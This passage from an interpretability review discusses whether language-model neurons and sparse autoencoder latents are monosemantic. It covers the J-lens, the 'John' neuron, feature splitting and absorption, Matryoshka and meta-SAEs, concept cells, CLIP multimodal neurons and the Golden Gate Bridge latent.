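All of this evidence concerns what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap asked what the neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so two unrelated passages can trigger the same contribution.

To read these vectors they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike logit weights, the J-lens includes an average of what later layers do with the vector. It considers a tiny change to the stream h at layer ℓ and token position t, and calculates how much this would change the final stream at the same position and later ones. For tiny changes the relationship is linear, so a matrix can describe it. The average matrix is

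J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Leaving out a normalisation step, the lens scores for a neuron's output vector w are

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. There is one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest ones belong to words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. If the neuron's activation is negative, it adds −w, so the order of the list reverses.

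The averaging separates a vector's general effect from its effect in one context. If a vector raises the logit for "John" by 3 in half of all contexts and by 1 in the other half, its average effect is 2. If it raises the logit by 3 in half and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens shows no effect. The lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of a model's layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy values to the original average, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings.

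### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes the word "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Someone who saw only these prompts about computer security and the New Testament would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although it promotes the same word in both cases. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it subtracts its output vector. A tool that read the vector with its original sign would therefore identify the words the neuron suppresses instead of those it promotes.

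Overall, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. For example, a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative has two meanings but never contributes both at once.

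Whether "John" is one concept is also debatable. The tool and the evangelist share little besides a name. Because the name is the same, the neuron has a single function in next-token prediction, but its activation doesn't indicate which John the text is about. For later layers, that information has to come from the rest of the stream. The J-lens outputs words, so two concepts that share a word look like one.

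The result is still evidence against the view that neurons are arbitrary bundles of concepts, since the output vectors of such neurons ought to contain several unrelated words. But a list of a vector's top words could miss small contributions that matter only when several neurons make them together, as with the three neurons for "social security". The lens also works worst in the early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the most mixing.

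### Stable outputs and distributed facts

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and they describe neurons as writing in an approximately fixed basis. Earlier work had suggested that the way a network represents a concept changes between layers.

This is in slight tension with one reason for using the J-lens, which is to correct for changes in representation between layers. The two are compatible if most of the change happens near the first and last layers. In the J-lens experiments, coherent content appeared only after an initial band of layers, and representations of the coming output replaced abstract concepts in the last few. A vector could keep its meaning across many of the layers in between.

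The other long-standing objection to neurons is that facts seem to be spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, just as Arora and colleagues' question about Dallas involved neurons for Texas and for capitals. So individual neurons can be interpretable even when a fact is spread over many of them.

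Gurnee and colleagues had already warned that this kind of combination is easy to mistake for superposition. Suppose a probe needs three neurons to identify living female football players. The neurons might be polysemantic and meaningful only when summed, or they might separately represent being alive, being female and playing football. The probe would score the same in both cases. Combining neurons that each represent one concept is also one way a model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition among them, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 different pairs.

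### More neurons in larger models

In November 2026, inneratom-ai challenged the idea that large language models are clean. It measured how many of the strongest neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the rise found in Tigges and colleagues' experiment. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
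|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons a model needs falls with model size in every family. In Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about twenty times as many. Some of this increase may come from inneratom-ai setting the budget as a percentage of each model's loss. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, a 2.9% budget allows the small model 0.087 of extra loss and the large one only 0.058.

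These counts don't measure what the neurons mean. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each contributing a single concept. It would be clean in Cammarata's sense but still far too complicated for a person to understand.

The falling share bears more directly on mixing. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, where neurons look least mixed. If a model must keep 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5% of tokens, but only 6% of its activations fall in those extremes. A description of only the extreme activations may therefore leave out many that matter in dense models. Weaker activations could be just as easy to describe, but that would need checking.

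inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to their expert. When a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens into groups. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

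### Superposition in the residual stream

Some of the disagreement may come from looking for superposition in the wrong part of the network. Linsefors expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension across the whole model, and 3.5 per dimension within each MLP.

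Interference would also be a bigger problem if features were in superposition in both places. With 50 other features active in a stream of this size, the reading of any one feature has a typical error of about 0.11. A neuron devoted to that feature can use a slightly negative bias to remove most of the error whenever the feature is absent. If the neuron served ten features, their errors would combine to about 0.35, the same bias would apply to all ten, and later neurons would still have to separate the ten features.

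If Linsefors is right, the evidence that individual neurons have one meaning is compatible with the evidence for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition and polysemantic neurons are separate matters, so the residual stream can be in superposition even if every neuron writing to it has one meaning. Researchers could then interpret the MLPs neuron by neuron and use sparse autoencoders only for the residual stream.

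Even if each neuron represented a single concept, the weights between neurons would not be easy to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the low-dimensional residual stream. Two components that are never active together can therefore have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. If the input and output directions of Llama's neurons were random, a typical overlap would be about 0.016, but among roughly 100 billion pairs of an earlier and a later neuron, a few would overlap by about 0.11 by chance. Someone reading the weights could mistake those pairs for parts of a circuit.

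Turner and colleagues don't share Linsefors's view of the neurons themselves, which they still describe as polysemantic. The hardest cases for Linsefors's view are the phrase neurons in Pythia's early layers and the latent for Arabic script, which Bricken and colleagues found in an MLP where no single neuron represents the script. Both cases come from MLP neurons in small models that have a great many phrases or scripts to distinguish. These cases may disappear in larger models, or early layers may mix concepts at every model size.

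### A common test

Studies on the two sides have used different models, texts, thresholds and ideas of what counts as one concept. A direct test would apply the same procedure to random samples of neurons, latents and directions from the same layer of one model. Some earlier studies have made comparisons of this kind. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with dictionary directions in psychophysical experiments, which measure people's perception under controlled conditions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the principal components of the activations did better than neurons in a user study and on two measures of how accurately the explanations reflect what the network does.

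Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) used the same score for sparse autoencoders and the language models they came from. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if a unit's activations have the same distribution for two concepts and reaches its maximum if the distributions don't overlap. Such a score depends on which concepts the researchers compare, so they would have to decide how broad a concept is before looking at any unit.

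Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect the titles of scientific papers and found one whose F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 on their test data. Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest were section titles. The neuron therefore responds to a single concept only if that concept is "title" rather than "paper title". A researcher who chooses the label after seeing the activations can always pick the broader one.

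The researchers could instead draw up a hierarchy of concepts beforehand, such as paper title, title and heading of any kind, and score every unit at each level. To tell a neuron for politicians from one for politics or one for people, they would need to include political passages that name no politician and passages about people outside politics. They should also test the same share of each unit's activations, since a random direction is active to some degree on every input. Because of cases like "John", they should describe what triggers a unit separately from what it contributes.

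If the superposition account is right, neurons should do little better than random directions at every level, and latents should do much better than both. If Cammarata is right, neurons should score close to latents. The ranking might also change between levels, which would mean that part of the dispute was about how broad a concept can be. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% figure, which would be much more informative if it also tested latents and random directions in the same way.

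## Can features be divided into smaller features?

Disputes about neurons are often about how broad a concept may be, and the same problem arises for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A latent for punctuation could be a single feature, or it could cover separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. A latent for Albert Einstein could be a single feature or a combination of features such as "scientist" and "German".

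Researchers have at least three tests of whether a feature is indivisible:

- **Growth:** the feature remains a single latent when researchers train a larger dictionary, instead of giving way to several narrower latents.
- **Sums:** the feature's direction is not a sum of a few other feature directions.
- **Use:** the network never uses one part of the feature without the rest.

The tests can give conflicting results. For instance, the direction for "queen" may be a sum of directions for royalty and femaleness even if later layers respond only to the combination. The growth test depends on the autoencoder as well as the network, since a latent may split in a larger dictionary only because the split lowers the autoencoder's loss. Only the use test directly concerns what the network computes, and researchers have rarely run it.

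### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, using examples such as base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In their dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to be active on every token of base64 strings. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents together covered the same tokens. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

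Distinguishing letters from digits helps predict text. The tokenizer merges two neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit can't follow a single-digit token. The latent for digits therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the latent for letters does. Similarly, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose supports general words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower latent in a larger dictionary, for "the" in writing about machine learning, supports "dataset" and "classifier".

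Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that the broad latents in a small dictionary each summarise a cluster. On this account, only the broad latents can be divided. But the latents did not form a simple tree, because latents at one dictionary size could merge as well as split at the next.

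The different predictions, unlike splitting alone, are evidence that the narrower latents reflect something in the model. A large dictionary can split even a feature that has no meaningful parts. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents covered different parts of the same two clouds.

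Makelov and colleagues found that an autoencoder had spread a GPT-2 property with only two possible values over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different causal roles.

### The algebra of absorption

Sometimes a general latent remains in a larger dictionary but stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption and traces it to the sparsity penalty.

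Suppose a network represents "starts with a" by the direction p and "starts with ap" by the direction c, at right angles and both of length 1. Every word that starts with "ap" also starts with "a", so the activation for "arm" is p and the activation for "apple" is p + c. An autoencoder with two latents can store them in either of these ways:

| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| General latent: encoder, decoder | p, p | p − c, p |
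| Specific latent: encoder, decoder | c, c | c, p + c |
| Strengths on "arm" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "apple" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of "apple" | p + c | p + c |

In the absorbed version, the general latent's strength on "apple" is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the specific latent supplies both directions by itself. Both versions reconstruct every word perfectly, but the absorbed one needs only one active latent for "apple".

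Training can also get from one version to the other gradually. Let the general latent's encoder be p − δc and the specific latent's decoder be c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (absorbed). The strengths on "apple" are then 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

for every δ. If a share q₁ of words start with "ap" and a share q₂ start with "a" followed by some other letter, the average total strength is

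q₁(2 − δ) + q₂

With q₁ = 1% and q₂ = 5%, the penalty falls from 0.07 to 0.06 as δ rises to 1. Every small step towards absorption therefore reduces the penalty without loss of accuracy.

This calculation allows decoder directions of any length, but many autoencoders fix the length at 1. With that constraint, the absorbing latent needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41) to produce p + c, which is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents. A top-k rule also favours absorption, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another to be active.

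Training would favour absorption even if one later layer used p to spell words and another used c for something else. So the fact that the general latent does not activate on "apple" is not evidence that the network treats the word as an exception.

Shi and colleagues point out that the algebra covers only one family of solutions and doesn't prove that the best possible autoencoder would show absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained a small autoencoder on four known features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only alongside another, the autoencoder showed absorption as predicted. Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent still fired, but only at 0.22, when both features were on at full strength. Absorption was weaker but still occurred when the specific feature appeared without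 the general one 5% of the time.

### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling in Gemma 2 2B by giving the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recording activations at the word to be spelled. One latent appeared to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with s", about a fifth of the general latent's. However, it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Ablating only what remained of the latent after removing the probe's direction had no significant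 effect on the spelling.

This experiment comes close to the use test. It shows that the "short" latent can be divided, since the model uses one part of it for spelling and doesn't need the rest for that task. It doesn't show what the rest does, or whether "starts with s" itself has parts.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Allowing more active latents made the letter latents fire on more of the right words, but also on more of the wrong ones. The researchers concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not be enough to solve absorption. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts absorption only when the general latent does not fire at all and a single other latent dominates. It also relies on thresholds they chose by hand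 and on one spelling task.

Some splitting is harmless. Another autoencoder had one latent for tokens starting with "L" and another for those starting with "l", and someone who needs the general feature can combine the two. But someone using a latent for "starts with s, except in short and some other words" can't tell from the latent that it has exceptions.

### Stitching autoencoders together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary was canonical, meaning unique, complete and made up of indivisible units. They moved latents between autoencoders to test whether a larger dictionary only split or absorbed the latents of a smaller one. If so, the larger dictionary would contain little new information.

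In one study, researchers compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. For each latent in a larger autoencoder, they looked for the most similar direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel. Adding a novel latent to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions. Adding a latent above the threshold usually made them worse, because the autoencoder then counted the same information twice, so the researchers instead used these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller autoencoder.

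The dictionary of 768 latents was incomplete. The dictionary of 1,536 had 657 latents that were novel by comparison, and adding them all to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Retraining alone can't explain so many novel latents, because 94% of latents had a counterpart in a comparison of dictionaries of the same size.

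Some latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations, because each resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, represents a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

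### Taking the Einstein latent apart

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an autoencoder whose inputs are the decoder directions of another autoencoder. They trained 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 autoencoder, using about four meta-latents per direction.

The direction of the Einstein latent broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The direction of the latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary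 autoencoders of about the same size.

These results show that many directions in a large dictionary have interpretable parts in common, but the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Suppose the direction for each scientist is the sum of a shared direction and an individual one of equal length at right angles to it. A single "scientist" meta-latent would then explain half the variance in each direction and none of what distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck. The multiple-choice test would probably not reveal this, because the four wrong answers were random latents. Choosing between Einstein, Planck and Heisenberg would be a harder test.

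The shared part could also have several causes:

- The network may represent Einstein as a combination of "scientist", "German" and other features.
- It may have a separate, indivisible Einstein feature, and the latent may have absorbed "scientist" because the two occur together.
- It may have overlapping directions for Einstein and Planck because the names call for similar next words, without any separate "scientist" feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest such a reason for the tight clusters they found.

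The meta-SAE can't distinguish these cases because, as Shi and colleagues note, it reconstructs the decoder's weights without testing activations or interventions. Its results are good evidence that the latents of that dictionary often count as divisible under the sum test, but weaker evidence that the network's own features do.

### Parents that return

Peng and colleagues argue that divisible latents are a sign that the dictionary is too small or too sparse. Their recovery principle, extended to features in a hierarchy, predicts that a large enough autoencoder will recover both a general "parent" feature and its more specific "children". If a parent disappears as the dictionary grows, it should return when the dictionary grows further.

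A hierarchy complicates what it means to recover a feature. If a child with strength z_c never appears without its parent, then for any positive number λ

z_p·p + z_c·c = (z_p + λz_c)·p + z_c·(c − λp)

The two sides use different directions and strengths for the same activation, so the activation doesn't determine the child's direction. But each latent is active on exactly the same inputs on both sides, so the prediction is about when latents fire rather than their directions.

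Absorption corresponds to a negative λ. With λ = −1, for example, the parent latent's strength becomes z_p − z_c, which is negative on any input where the child is stronger than the parent. Peng and colleagues assume that such inputs exist, and latents can't have negative strengths, so this exact form of absorption is ruled out. In Chanin and colleagues' algebra, both features always have a strength of 1, so the difference is never negative.

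The researchers tested the prediction on their two text-embedding models with three known hierarchies: the first one and two letters of 200,000 words, cities grouped by country and continent, and about 123,000 species grouped from kingdom down to genus. For each category, they used part of the data to find the single latent and threshold that best identified it, then scored that pair on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, which had 65,536 and 131,072 latents.

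The letter "a" in Gemini Embedding 2 shows a parent disappearing and returning. This table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the selected "a" latent was active:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of the cases. The largest dictionary still had those narrower latents, but the "a" latent fired alongside them. Splitting was therefore reversible in this case, contrary to the idea that larger dictionaries only become more specific.

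However, the largest dictionaries also had more active latents, 128 per text instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. Chanin and colleagues also attribute the problem to sparsity, but they conclude that changing it is not enough to solve the problem. The two studies used different kinds of activation, and nobody has yet shown that parents return in the residual stream.

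This result suggests another interpretation of the meta-SAE experiment. Leask and colleagues' dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents per token stayed between 35 and 44. If the model represents more features than that at each token, even the largest dictionary would have had to combine some of them.

### Latents as molecules

Peng and colleagues compare such combinations to molecules made of atomic features. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat", and the texts that mention a pet always specify one of the two animals. What an autoencoder learns depends on how many latents it can spare for the family:

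| Latents available | Directions learned | Is there a latent for all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" | yes |
| 2 | "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | no |
| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | yes |

With two latents, both still contain the "pet" direction, although neither fires for every pet. A general feature can therefore seem to disappear from a dictionary while its direction remains.

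To look for molecules in real dictionaries, the researchers treated the latents of the largest Gemini dictionary as atoms. In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, the "ap" latent was roughly 0.84 times the "ap" atom plus 0.34 times the "a" atom. In the dictionary of 4,096, one latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and its direction was a mixture of atoms for these subjects. So a latent can look polysemantic because the dictionary has too few latents to separate related topics.

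Defining every latent in the largest dictionary as an atom partly assumes the answer, because an even larger dictionary might divide those latents again. Leask and colleagues broke down latents from a large dictionary into latents from a smaller one, and Peng and colleagues did the reverse. Being able to rewrite one set of directions in terms of another therefore doesn't show which set is more basic.

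Regardless of this choice, the model also predicts that latents sharing an atom should have similar directions, and that the similarity should disappear once the atom has its own latent. Among 22 latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest. This supports the molecular account, although the number of active latents also doubled between these sizes. Training a meta-SAE on the largest dictionary would test the account further. If that dictionary's latents are atoms, most of the shared parts that Leask and colleagues found should be gone.

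Peng and colleagues also searched that dictionary for pairs in which a broad latent was active on most of a narrower latent's inputs. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Full absorption would have left the "potatoes" latent inactive on texts about hash browns, so the broad latents in these pairs were not fully absorbed. But the search could find only broad latents that remained active, so it doesn't show how many others had been absorbed.

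### Matryoshka autoencoders

A different solution is to change the training so that general latents stay useful. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) arranges latents in nested groups. In the main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss was the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors, plus a term that kept latents from going unused.

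The earlier algebra shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains the general latent but not the specific one. If the general latent fires on "apple", the group reconstructs p but misses c, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the group misses both p and c, for a squared error of 2. Absorption still reduces the total strength by 1, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so full absorption no longer lowers the loss when the penalty weight λ is below 1.

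The first test of the method used artificial data with a known hierarchy, where an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the general features and the Matryoshka version did not. The next used a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

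They then compared the method with an ordinary autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | Ordinary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka version was also better at separating a targeted concept from others, but it took about 50% longer to train. Changing the training objective removed most of the absorption while the language model stayed the same, so much of the absorption comes from the objective.

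A hierarchy among the latents of a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder doesn't show that the network has the same hierarchy, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the nesting supplies one in advance. Suppose a network has three equally common punctuation features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another. If a small group has only one latent for them, a latent along their average explains 47% of their squared length, while one along a single feature explains 36%. The group would therefore learn a "punctuation" latent even if the network never used punctuation as a category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also warns that the method doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

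### The missing causal experiment

To find out whether the Einstein feature can be divided in the network, researchers would have to change one part of it while leaving the others unchanged. They could first ask the network for Einstein's country of birth, his profession or the title of one of his papers. Then they could replace the "German" part of the activation with an equally strong "French" part, and separately replace "scientist" with "composer".

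If the first change altered only answers about countries and the second only answers about professions, the network would be using the parts separately. If both changes disrupted all the answers equally, or neither had any effect, the meta-SAE's parts would be poor candidates for smaller features. Researchers should also remove only what remains after subtracting the shared parts. If the model could then no longer give the titles of Einstein's papers but still described him as a German scientist, it would have an individual Einstein feature alongside the general ones.

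Any large change to a model's activations can disrupt the model, so the experiment would need controls that use random vectors of the same length and parts of the features for unrelated people. The prompts should include people who share only one of Einstein's properties, such as German composers and French physicists. Tracing which later neurons or attention heads use each part would also help, because a model might use "German" separately in one layer and respond only to the whole combination in another.

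## How an entity recognised across languages relates to neurons

If a model represents Albert Einstein as a combination of "scientist", "German" and other features, the same features should be active when the input is his Chinese name, 爱因斯坦, or a photograph of him. These inputs have no tokens in common, so any shared representation must form inside the network. It could be one neuron, a small group of neurons, or a direction spread across many neurons, and it might exist only in some layers.

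### Concept cells in the human brain

Neuroscientists had already faced this question. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. The electrodes picked up about 1,000 signals from single cells and small groups of cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. The patients looked at roughly 90 pictures of people, animals, objects and places, and more than 100 of the signals responded to at least one picture.

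One human neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her printed name. A printed name looks nothing like a face, so the neuron must have been responding to something more abstract than appearance. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

The researchers did not conclude that the patient had one cell for Halle Berry, because some cells responded to more than one person or object and a short session could cover only a tiny part of what a patient knew. They also argued that if each cell responded to just one thing, they would have been unlikely to find this one so quickly. If a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to one of them, 90 pictures should excite about nine cells in 1,000. For about 130 in 1,000 to respond, each cell would have to respond to around 16 of the 10,000. Even then,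 93% of the responding cells would respond to only one of the 90 pictures, and so would look as if they were dedicated to one person or thing.

This calculation assumes that all cells are equally selective and that the pictures are a random sample of what each patient knows, although the researchers partly chose them to suit the patients' interests. It still shows how easily a small sample can make a cell look more selective than it is.

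### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, on as many inputs as they like. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) examined CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. A neuron near the end of the picture network fires for photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character, and pictures of the word "spider", which the network receives as pixels, just as it does photographs.

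CLIP learns to produce similar outputs for pictures with similar captions. A photograph of someone dressed as Spider-Man and a comic book cover with the character's name on it tend to have similar captions, so training encourages CLIP to combine these inputs.

The Spider-Man neuron also fires for real spiders, and a neuron for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama. Such neurons respond to a cluster of associated things centred on one person or character. If CLIP distinguishes the Obamas from each other, it must use either how strongly this Barack Obama neuron fires or the activations of other neurons.

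Goh and colleagues also showed that written words can override an object's appearance. When they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Words and objects therefore affect the same outputs, but the label altered the input image, so the experiment can't show how much any one neuron contributed. A more direct test would be to remove the Spider-Man neuron and check whether CLIP still recognises him in each form.

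### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known example of an entity recognised across languages is the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions.

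To test other languages, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The latent fired strongly in all six, and its average activation was higher than any other latent's. A shared sound can't explain this, because although the Greek and Korean sentences spell out the English name in their own scripts, the Russian one translates it as "golden gates".

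The latent also fired on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. The model itself must therefore represent pictures and descriptions of the bridge along a similar direction by its middle layer.

In the steering experiment, Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can control what the model writes about. But no ordinary input produces such a high activation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the model uses the direction at normal strengths. Removing the latent would test whether the model needs it to recognise the bridge in Greek or in a photograph.

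*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" on the grounds that most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the description very well, and weaker ones fitted it less well. The two claims are compatible if weak activations are far more common than strong ones. Like Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues put more weight on the strong activations.

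Many entities have no latent of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. The researchers estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A combination of latents could still identify an entity that has no latent of its own. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

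### Matching latents to neurons

Anthropic described the bridge concept as "a specific combination of neurons" when it announced these results. The autoencoder does not show this directly, because its input is the residual stream, which all the earlier MLP neurons contribute to. The bridge latent could therefore reflect the activity of one neuron or of thousands.

Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from the dictionary of 1 million and calculated each one's correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers inspected some of these best matches and found almost no resemblance between what the neuron and the latent responded to. These figures don't cover the bridge latent, which comes from the larger dictionary.

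A correlation of 0.3 rules out a neuron that simply duplicates the latent, but several other arrangements could produce it:

| Arrangement | Correlation with the best neuron |
|---|---|
| The latent's strength is the sum of 11 independent neurons that vary equally | 1/√11, or 0.30 |
| A neuron fires whenever the latent does, and equally often for ten other rare subjects | about 1/√11, or 0.30 |
| The latent's strength is the sum of 1,000 independent neurons that vary equally | 1/√1,000, or 0.03 |

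In the first case, each of the 11 neurons could have a clear meaning, such as "San Francisco" or "suspension bridge". In the second, one neuron could be essential for recognising the bridge and also respond to other landmarks. The low correlations therefore don't show that the latent is spread over very many neurons. The lack of resemblance between latents and neurons is better evidence against the first two cases, though it depends on the researchers' own judgement of a random set of examples.

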